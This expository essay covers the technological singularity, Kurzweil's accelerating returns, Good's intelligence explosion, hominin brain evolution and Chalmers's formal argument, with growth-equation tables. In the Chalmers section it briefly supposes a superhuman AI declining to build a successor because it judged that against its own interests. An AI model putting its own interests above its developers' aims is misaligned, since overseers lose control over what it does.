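# The technological singularity and human evolution

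## What the technological singularity is, and the evolutionary record it is compared with

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which intelligence above the human level makes technological change too fast and too deep to predict. Most writers expect that intelligence to come from machines, though some expect it from altered or augmented humans. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no well-defined value, such as x = 0 for the function 1/x. It is a metaphor when applied to history, and writers have meant different things by it. Many of them also claim that technology which raises intelligence continues the process that produced the human mind. Judging that claim requires knowledge of both biology and computer science.

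### From von Neumann to Vinge

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea of a technological singularity to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. Adams later extended the law to thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The word "singularity" goes back to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann that his friend Ulam (1958) recalled in an obituary, *John von Neumann*. They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its present form. Ulam was summarising, so nobody can tell which of the two men chose the word, and the remark does not mention thinking machines. Von Neumann's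 own 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, raised a different worry. It argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had run out of the geographical and political room that had kept it safe.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. It opens by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. Good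 thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended, but nobody did. His argument leaves open how much better each machine would be than the one before, and how long each redesign would take.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave the idea the form in which most people now meet it. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, read von Neumann as thinking of normal progress, and made superhuman intelligence the essence of the matter. He saw four routes to it:

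- computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as one such entity;
- interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman;
- biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first route is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. Vinge called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, a term that now covers any use of tools, interfaces, drugs or genetic change to raise effective human intelligence. He thought amplification was very likely the easier route. All the routes except the biological one depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He doubted that governments could stop it, because whoever banned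 an advance would let a competitor get it first.

Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, engineers would fail to automate the design work that further hardware improvement requires, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Progress would end, though the result would look like a golden age.

In the same paper, Vinge offered a comparison with evolution as his best analogy for the singularity. He argued that animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection can work, whereas humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would, in his view, create a regime as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. The analogy compares how fast solutions are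 found, and does not by itself establish that the singularity would be a continuation of evolution.

### Three ideas under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), complained that people were treating three separate ideas as one. The first is accelerating change, in which advances in technology speed up later advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The second is the intelligence explosion, in which technology that improves on human minds creates a feedback loop, because better minds make better technology. The third is a limit to prediction, which he called the event horizon after the boundary of a black hole, because minds better than ours would produce a future different in kind from anything we can picture.

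The ideas support one another in these modest forms, but Yudkowsky pointed out that their ambitious forms contradict one another. For example, some believers in accelerating change hold that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. Extending today's curve for computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, means assuming that such minds are predictable and that they will not make chips improve faster.

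Even in their modest forms, accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion and an unpredictable future need not occur together. Technology could keep accelerating without ever producing a mind smarter than its makers. Vinge thought this would produce a glut of technical riches that was never properly absorbed, and he declined to call it the singularity. An intelligence explosion could begin after decades of stagnation if one machine design crossed the threshold. Some forecasting would still be possible during an explosion. A weak chess player can predict that he will lose to a strong program even though he can't predict its moves, and the laws of physics would still constrain a superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest). Conversely, a single superintelligence that never improved itself would make the future hard to foresee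 even without an explosion.

These distinctions matter more now that heads of AI companies have begun to say the singularity is here. In July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken only of its "foothills". Shivam observes in *AI singularity explained* that they were using one word for different positions. Altman's 2025 essay had described only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help design more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the threshold had not been met, and cited Altman's expectation that AI might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, objected that "Rapid progress is not itself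 the singularity."

*Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) contains a lecture that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October 2026. He told the audience that the singularity had begun, meaning that AI drastically speeds up science and technology until humans struggle to keep up. This definition is closest to accelerating change. Because Yampolskiy defines the singularity differently, he and Clark could agree on every fact about 2026 and still disagree about whether it has started.

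### Four kinds of growth

Much of the argument depends on the shape of a curve, and people often call any curve that gets steep "exponential." The table shows four quantities that all start at 1.

| Step | Linear | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 |
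| 5 | 6 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount at each step, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, here 2. In the doubly exponential column, the number of doublings per step doubles, from one to two to four. The results become enormous, but the formula gives a finite number for every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises so steeply with size that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The column follows 5/(5 − t), where t is the step. The first doubling takes 2.5 steps, the next 1.25 and the next 0.625, so infinitely many doublings fit within five steps. The quantity only catches up with the linear one at step 4, but it reaches 500 by step 4.99. Mathematicians call the end point a finite-time singularity. The model must fail there because limits that the formula leaves out, such as energy or raw materials, prevent any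 quantity from becoming infinite.

The equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the quantity and k is a constant, covers three of the four cases. Growth is linear when p = 0, exponential when p = 1 and hyperbolic when p is above 1 (the table uses p = 2). Coal output that doubles at a fixed interval grows exponentially, so Adams's straight line to infinity requires something steeper. Fast exponential growth in machines' abilities could be enough to carry them past human understanding, so a technological singularity in Vinge's sense does not require hyperbolic growth.

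### Natural selection and the hominin record

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit some of the differences, and that some differences affect how many offspring survive. Helpful variants then become more common over the generations. Selection has no foresight, so it cannot favour a variant that is harmful now because it would be useful later. Its pace is limited by reproduction, and a human generation takes decades. It also does not steadily improve any one organ. Tattersall (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, stresses that single genes often affect many traits, so an improvement in one may worsen another, and that selection more typically keeps a population stable by selecting against its extremes.

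Hominins are the members of the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage five to seven million years ago. The brain volumes below are averages from Tattersall, or estimates where only one skull is known. The average chimpanzee brain has a volume of 405 millilitres.

| Hominin | Approximate date (years ago) | Brain volume (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 |
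| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 million | 300–350 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million | 609 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 2–1.5 million | 825 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 | 959 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 175,000 or earlier–40,000 | 1,415 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Upper Palaeolithic | roughly 50,000–12,000 | 1,499 |
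| *Homo sapiens*, today | present | 1,330 |

Brains grew about fourfold in seven million years, but much less steadily than the table suggests. Australopiths, the group around *Australopithecus*, were making stone tools more than 2.6 million years ago without any matching growth in brain size. African skulls from between about two million and 900,000 years ago show no consistent trend. Brains then grew separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*, mostly in jumps that coincide with new species. *Homo naledi* still had a small brain, about 512 ml, around 300,000 years ago. The average human brain has shrunk by about 11 per cent since its Upper Palaeolithic peak.

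Brain volume is a rough guide to intelligence, partly because bigger bodies have bigger brains. According to the Australian Museum's figures, *Homo heidelbergensis* had nearly three times the brain volume of *Australopithecus afarensis*, but brain size as a share of body weight rose only from 1.3 to 1.9 per cent.

### Culture as a second inheritance

Humans inherit culture as well as genes. Many animals learn from one another, and chimpanzees have local traditions, but those traditions rarely build up. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that the most complex known chimpanzee tools have three parts. In cumulative culture, each generation adds to what it received, until people possess knowledge that no single person could have invented. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, describe the "ratchet effect" behind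 it, by which people keep an innovation and build the next one on it.

Bitter manioc root contains cyanide, and long leaching and toasting make it edible. A clever cook who shortened this process would notice nothing wrong, yet amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* uses this case to show that a tradition can hold more knowledge than the people who follow it. It argues more broadly that modest intelligence, spread over a population and applied over many generations, can produce adaptations that no lone genius could.

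The start of this process is hard to date. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when toolmakers began to fix stone points to shafts. Colagè and d'Errico examined what kind of teaching or imitation each of 103 Palaeolithic cultural traits would have needed to survive. They infer that people could explain things openly to one another at least 600,000 years ago, and that the crucial period for modern language fell between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago.

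Selection can act on culture too, since some practices spread and others die out. But culture often changes faster than genes do. People can learn from someone other than a parent, improve a technique within their lifetime and pass the improvement on, and they can do all this deliberately. One point in dispute is whether this process is still evolution in the biologist's sense or only resembles it.

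### AI in December 2026

Machines now take part in that accumulation. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) counts the hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-standing open problems that mathematicians have solved with AI since September. Clark rates AI systems above the vast majority of software engineers. He also lists viruses that researchers have designed with AI, largely AI-designed drugs now in trials, and AI that runs laboratory equipment remotely. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician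 just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves open whether this kind of intelligence extends far beyond mathematics and code. In remarks reported in August by The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that AI still lacked continual learning, so using it was like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

### Four positions

There are four competing views of where this leads. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and others hold that technology continues biological evolution, under what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. Those who followed Good expect self-improving machines to break with evolution, because a machine that designs its successor does not have to wait for humans to reproduce or learn. Advocates of enhancement want people to raise their own intelligence so that machines do not surpass them. Sceptics think progress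 will slow before any intelligence explosion, because ideas get harder to find or resources run short.

Some of the disagreements are about measurement: whether growth over the long record really accelerates towards a singularity at a finite date, and whether AI already speeds up AI research. Biology bears on whether greater intelligence continued to give a net advantage in the human lineage, and on whether evolution tends towards intelligence at all. No measurement can settle the remaining dispute, which is whether humans would have any reason to welcome machine successors even if they did continue evolution.

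## The case that technology continues biological evolution

Ray Kurzweil, whose inventions include machines that read print and recognise speech, has made the best-known case that technology continues biological evolution. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes noticing in the 1970s that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, even when they work. He therefore began to chart how fast different technologies were improving, and from these charts he developed a general claim about evolution, which he applies to both living things and machines.

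### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that an evolutionary process works by feedback, using the methods produced by one stage to create the next. His main biological example is DNA, which recorded the design of organisms and let later variations build on what had already worked. The basic body plans of animals appeared in the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, and organs such as the brain could then develop quickly within them. Engineers likewise use computers to design the next computers. If each stage makes the next one easier, the stages should get shorter, and Kurzweil concludes that the pace rises exponentially.

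In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil argues that order grows as evolution proceeds, and he defines order as information that fits a purpose. A longer recording of radiation from space holds more data but no more order. A theory that replaces several older ones can increase order while reducing complexity. The purpose is survival for living things, and making money for a program that evolves stock market strategies. This definition lets him compare organisms with machines, but it gives no unit for measuring order in both.

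Human ancestors could think abstractly and had thumbs suited to handling objects, and they began to make tools. Kurzweil accepts that other animals make tools too, but he thinks their skill soon levels off, whereas humans record each technology and build the next one on it. This is the same idea as the ratchet of cumulative culture. Tools eventually changed faster than genes could, and from then on, in his account, evolution advanced mainly through technology. He therefore calls technological evolution "a continuation of" biological evolution. He expects the next stage to join biological thinking to machine thinking.

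The intervals Kurzweil gives get shorter at every step. The first cells took billions of years and the great changes of the Cambrian took tens of millions, while *Homo sapiens* emerged within hundreds of thousands. Fire and sharp-edged tools needed tens of thousands of years to develop and spread, but the web needed only a few. In 2005 he plotted such milestones against the time that passed before the next one. With both axes logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and cells with nuclei to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the web. Expecting critics to suspect him of choosing convenient events, he also combined fifteen lists, most of them by other people, and found the same trend. Researchers who later refitted such milestones have disagreed with him about the shape of the curve.

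Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong because they expect the current pace of progress to continue. He cites biochemists who doubted in 1990 that anyone could read the whole human genome in fifteen years, because a year's work had covered only one ten-thousandth of it. But an amount that doubles yearly grows ten-thousandfold in a little over thirteen years, and the project finished on time. He extends this reasoning to all technology, arguing that if its pace doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This extrapolation is much weaker than the genome example because nobody can count years of progress the way researchers count the letters of a genome.

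### Six epochs

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to where information is stored.

| Epoch | Where the information is | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | DNA |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains |
| 3. Brains | Patterns in nerve cells | Technology |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software | Machines that master the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
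| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains joined to computers | A much larger, mostly nonbiological intelligence that spreads beyond Earth |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy organised for computing | – |

He calls the link between epochs "indirection," meaning that evolution creates a capability and then works through it. For example, genes produced brains, which people then used to produce computers.

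Kurzweil's first epoch contains no organisms that reproduce, so it has no natural selection. He uses "evolution" to mean any growth of ordered information, and natural selection is one way to produce it. Many biologists would not accept such a broad definition.

To show why technology took over from biology, Kurzweil compares their speeds. He estimates that the most advanced mammals added about one cubic inch (16 millilitres) of brain every 100,000 years. Hominin brains grew at about the same average rate, though unevenly, gaining roughly 1,130 millilitres in the seven million years between *Sahelanthropus* and the people of the Upper Palaeolithic. In 2005, Kurzweil estimated that computers were doubling in capacity every year. He concedes that neither brain size nor computing capacity determines intelligence by itself.

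### How growth outlasts each method

Kurzweil argues that technology can keep improving exponentially even though no single technology does so for ever. He describes each method, or "paradigm", as following an S-curve: it improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. As it levels off, investors fund alternatives, one of which is usually already in use in some niche. A series of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can add up to continuous exponential growth. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller and still keep the vacuum. By then manufacturers were already using transistors in portable radios, and transistors became the basis of the next computers.

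His main example is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine Kurzweil worked out how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation. The plot spans five methods:

- electromechanical calculators, like those behind the 1890 US census;
- machines built from relays, which codebreakers used in the Second World War;
- vacuum-tube computers, one of which predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS;
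- computers built from separate transistors, which engineers used in the first space launches;
- integrated circuits, which pack many transistors onto one chip.

Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of these.

Kurzweil's points for computing power per dollar curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth gives a straight line. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Over sixteen years, the first rate would multiply it by about 40, the second by 256 and the third by 65,536.

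Kurzweil explains the shortening by a second feedback, in which cheaper computing attracts more investment. His model shows what each feedback contributes. Let W stand for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If computing power is proportional to W, and W grows in proportion to computing power, then dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant. That is ordinary exponential growth, the case p = 1. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, at a rate g, the equation becomes dW/dt = c·e^(gt)·W, and growth is doubly exponential. (The solution that Kurzweil printed has t² in the exponent, which is slower, but his assumptions do lead to the result he claims.)

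Growth stays finite in both versions. Kurzweil expects it to stay finite in reality too, though he thinks it will look vertical to people without enhanced minds. His singularity is therefore a limit on what those people can follow, not a finite-time singularity.

Critics often reply that exponential growth uses up its resources, as when rabbits multiply in a new habitat until they run short of food. Kurzweil answers that evolution draws on two nearly unlimited resources, the order it has already built up and the variety in its surroundings. Mutations and changing environments provide this variety in biology, as human ingenuity and changing markets do in technology. He grants that matter and energy limit how much computing is possible, but does not expect civilisation to approach that limit in this century. His answer is more convincing for ideas than for the electricity and factories that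 computing also needs to grow.

The plot is good evidence that computing changed methods four times without losing speed, but it does not guarantee a fifth change. It also measures the price of calculation, not the intelligence of software. Kurzweil accepts this and calls hardware necessary but not sufficient.

### Why he expects the outcome to stay human

Kurzweil insists that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". He argues that the machines descend from humans, who design them, and that people will merge with them. He also defines humans as the species that seeks to extend its physical and mental reach beyond current limits, so he sees becoming something more as typically human.

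Kurzweil's account of how machines descend from humans has changed. In 2001 he thought the most compelling route to machine intelligence was to scan the human brain and copy its design. AI developers instead trained artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil bases the kinship between humans and machines on the language and purpose that people have put into them. "It did not come from Mars," he says of AI. This connection is looser than a copied brain would be, but it fits today's AI better.

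Descent alone is a weak reason for calling the machines human. People descend from small-brained apes and are very unlike them. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kurzweil quotes in his 2005 book, also stresses descent. But he calls the robots he expects in the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs", which suggests that they will succeed humans rather than be human. Kurzweil's claim therefore depends mainly on the merger.

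He has long expected nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller, to enter the brain's capillaries and connect its neurons to computers. Such a link may not be possible. Even if someone builds one, the biological part of the combined mind would stay about the same size while the machine part kept growing, so most of the thinking would soon be nonbiological. He predicts that the new intelligences would be devoted to people who refused enhancement, since looking after them would take only a trivial share of those minds' capacity.

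The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune quotes beside Kurzweil, objects that someone who changes too much may not survive the process. The person left at the end might be somebody else, and nobody would notice the death. Kurzweil raised this difficulty himself in 2001. He imagined a scan of his brain running on a computer while he was still alive, and concluded that the copy would not be him. He then imagined surgeons replacing his neurons a few at a time. He would feel like the same man throughout, but the result would be the same as making the copy and destroying the original. He noted in response that the body constantly replaces its own particles, and he left the puzzle open. His claim about civilisation does not depend on the answer, because a civilisation could remain human in his sense even if no individual lived through the change.

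### His dates and his record

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange messages with a machine and with people and try to pick out the machine. In 2005 he predicted the singularity for 2045, and he has kept to both dates since. He based the 2029 date partly on hardware. He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. In 2005 he expected software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a machine that could pass the test a few years later.

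Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*, published in 2024, keeps both dates but changes what the second one refers to. In 2005 he defined the singularity as a period of change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In the new book, it is the merger itself, in which people connect their brains to artificial neurons in the cloud and expand their intelligence millions of times by 2045. Under this definition, a superintelligence that remained separate from people would not bring about the singularity, however much it sped up science. Kurzweil still places humanity in the fourth epoch. He expects the fifth to begin when a machine passes the Turing test, although he does not expect the brain connections that define that epoch until the 2030s.

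Kurzweil's 2029 date has held up well. AI experts surveyed in 2018 expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022, the consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting website, matched Kurzweil's date. It later moved as early as 2026, which led him to joke that he had joined the slow camp. He also remarks that a machine able to solve any mathematical problem instantly would have to hide this to pass as a person. The AI proofs of 2026 make that remark seem less fanciful.

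His 2001 essay is old enough to check, and its results are mixed.

| Forecast in 2001 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2010, glasses and contact lenses write images onto the retina, and computers disappear as separate objects | In 2024 Kurzweil described smartphones as people's all-day companions |
| Within ten years, life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | It did not, and he now gives a date in the early 2030s |
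| Moore's law ends by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits take over | In 2024 he still wrote of transistors' physical limits as lying ahead |
| In the 2010s, computers learn to read and understand documents, and can then read all the world's literature | Language models trained on vast amounts of text were doing much of this by the early 2020s |

*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report from ma.hu, gives the new date for life expectancy. By that date, the original forecast was off by about twenty years.

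Computing power allows a more exact check. The formula Kurzweil fitted to his twentieth-century data implies that a dollar would buy about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. In 2024 Kurzweil reported a gain of about 11,200 times, roughly a twentieth of that. But the formula predicts such fast growth that it reaches 11,200 times its 2005 level in 2019, so the actual gain was only about four years behind the prediction.

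The shape of the curve is a bigger problem for him. In 2001 he thought that computing power per dollar was doubling every year and that the doubling time was still shrinking. In 2024 he gave a doubling time of sixteen months. His new chart is roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, which indicates ordinary exponential growth without the extra acceleration that had surprised him in the 49 machines.

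A handful of forecasts is too few to settle how far to trust Kurzweil, but his errors follow a pattern. He was most accurate where progress depended on computation and software, and least accurate where it depended on the human body or on what people would wear. His 2029 forecast depends on computation and software, while his 2045 forecast requires devices inside living brains, so his record gives less reason to rely on the later date.

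### Teilhard, Huxley and the purpose of evolution

Before Kurzweil, the French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin also treated the human future as the next stage of evolution. In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), he argued that evolution had surrounded the Earth with a "noosphere", a layer of thought above the layer of living things. He believed that minds would converge on a final unity, which he called the Omega Point. In a 1947 essay, he had already welcomed electronic calculating machines as an aid to this collective thinking.

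The biologist Julian Huxley wrote an introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's book, but he did not share its theology. In his essay *Transhumanism* (1957), he compared humanity to someone who has suddenly become managing director of the business of evolution. He proposed the word "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity can transcend itself and still remain human. Huxley had in mind better social conditions and the scientific study of human possibilities, and machines play no significant part in the essay.

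Kurzweil's conclusion is closer to Teilhard's. In 2001 he wrote that evolution moves towards the unlimited intelligence, beauty and love that people attribute to God, but never reaches them. In *The Singularity*, a short statement published by Edge, he calls the merger with machines part of our destiny and treats the wish to leave humans as they are as nostalgia. But he says his forecasts rest on economics and don't depend on these ideas. Companies build more intelligent machines, he argues, because customers pay for them.

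### What "continuation" claims

The word "continuation" combines a factual, a causal and an evaluative claim, and accepting one does not commit anyone to the others.

The factual claim is that change has sped up in one unbroken pattern from the first cells to modern computers. People can test it against the dates of events if they agree on which events count. The sixteen-month doubling time is consistent with exponential growth, but it is evidence against Kurzweil's strongest version of the claim, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

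The causal claim is that the same mechanism drives biology and technology. In its weak form, the claim is only that evolution produced humans and humans produced technology. That is true, but it makes hydrogen bombs as much a continuation of evolution as computers are. Kurzweil needs the stronger form, in which selection preserves improvements and those improvements speed up later ones. He has a plausible counterpart to natural selection. When his company released a better speech recogniser, the previous version sold for perhaps a quarter of the price, and the company could not give away the one before that. However, engineers design variants with a goal in mind and natural selection has no goal, so both processes could accelerate for different reasons.

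The case also includes a value judgement, that people should welcome the next stage. Kurzweil makes it openly when he calls evolution the purpose of life and the singularity the goal of our civilisation. Neither the predicted dates nor the proposed mechanism can establish this judgement. Someone could accept all his charts and still regard the singularity as a danger to prevent. A person also doesn't have to accept the comparison with evolution to want a longer life and a better memory.

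## The case that self-improving machines would cause an intelligence explosion

Kurzweil treats intelligent machines as the latest stage of evolution. Writers who follow I. J. Good expect these machines to change how evolution works. Natural selection produced the human brain without a designer, but the first superhuman machine would design its successor, and each later generation would be a better designer than the one before.

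### From selection to design

Vernor Vinge compared how natural selection and human thought test solutions. In natural selection, as he put it, the world acts as its own simulator. A new variant has to exist in a living animal before selection can test it, and the test lasts until the animal has bred or died. A person who wants to cross a river can imagine trying several places and reject the dangerous ones without entering the water. Machines could run such imagined tests much faster, and could use them to test designs for better machines.

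Design has two further advantages over selection: a designer can plan ahead, and can copy whatever an earlier machine has learned. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, pointed out in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but training the second would cost little because its builders could transfer the first one's memory. Human culture has some of both advantages, since people plan and teach, so machine design would differ less from culture than from genetic evolution. But each child still needs years to learn what its parents know.

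Testing ideas by simulation works only as well as the simulator's model of the world. A machine can't discover how a new drug affects the liver by thinking faster unless somebody has already measured enough to simulate a liver. This limits AI research less than most other fields because its experiments run on computers, although they still take time.

Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind that thinks like a human but much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would involve a different quality of thought. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. This distinction matters because most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion describe faster or more numerous minds and only assume that these are as good as smarter ones.

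### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's reasoning as a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

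- There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers let "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" mean within decades, so the argument does not depend on anyone's forecast. He himself put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

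Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He measured intelligence by behaviour, so he could postpone the question of whether a simulation would be conscious. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it much faster by using theirs. This argument uses evolution only as proof that intelligence can be made, not as a model of how to make it. An opponent could reply that evolution needed enormous luck. Chalmers found this implausible, but human existence is poor evidence against it, because humans would have to exist to consider the question, however unlikely their evolution was.

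For the extension premise, Chalmers called a method of making intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot have cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, since researchers could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. AI developers have since done both, which supports this part of his argument.

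The case depends mostly on the amplification premise, which turns Good's argument into a series in which people build AI₁, AI₁ builds AI₂, and so on. Each step must be large enough for the steps to add up. To ensure this, Chalmers relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

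The thesis could fail if returns diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. However many generations followed, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Chalmers thought that returns were more likely to increase, because small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. He contrasted Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Yudkowsky has drawn a similar lesson from the evolution of hominin brains. The comparison with Turing is weak evidence, since Turing also had an education, colleagues and a field in which easy discoveries had yet to be made.

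Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers answered that the argument needs only some ability G that systems can use to build other systems with more of G. Programming ability is one candidate. The resulting explosion would matter to people if increases in G also increased other abilities, such as the ability to do science or wage war. This version of the argument fits the AI of 2026 better than the original. Models that write software better than most engineers might start the process even if they lack other human abilities, such as learning continually from experience. But the explosion might then be limited to programming and whatever depends on it.

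All three premises hold only "absent defeaters". Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, in that governments might ban the research, or an AI+ might decline to build a successor because it saw that a successor was not in its interests. Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle. Because the premises allow for defeaters, someone who expects a successful ban can still accept the whole argument. Diminishing returns do not count as a defeater, because they would mean that the ability itself was missing, so anyone who expects them has to reject a premise.

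### Solving the growth equation

The argument does not establish how fast an explosion would be. To estimate the speed, modellers need a rule that relates a system's current capability to its rate of improvement. They usually use the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A now stands for capability and the power p is called the growth exponent.

Moving the terms in A to one side gives A^(−p) dA = k dt, and both sides can then be integrated. If A starts at 1 and p is not exactly 1, the solution is

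A(t) = [1 − (p − 1)kt]^(−1/(p − 1)).

When p is below 1, the bracket grows with time and A grows as a power of t. For p = 0.5, the solution is (1 + kt/2)². When p is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential e^(kt). When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and the formula reaches infinity at t* = 1/((p − 1)k). In the table k is 1, so all four curves start at the same height and with the same slope.

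| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | 9.31 | no finite value |
| 5 | 12.25 | 148 | 1,024 | – |
| 9 | 30.25 | 8,103 | 10 billion | – |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no finite value | – |

The curves for p = 1 and p = 1.1 are hard to tell apart at first. The roboticist Hans Moravec solved the same equation in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) and found that an exponent closer to 1 delays the singularity but does not eliminate it. With an exponent of 1.01, the singularity occurs at time 100.

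The exponent also determines how the doubling time changes, because each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. Each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last at p = 0.5, the same time at p = 1, and half as long at p = 2.

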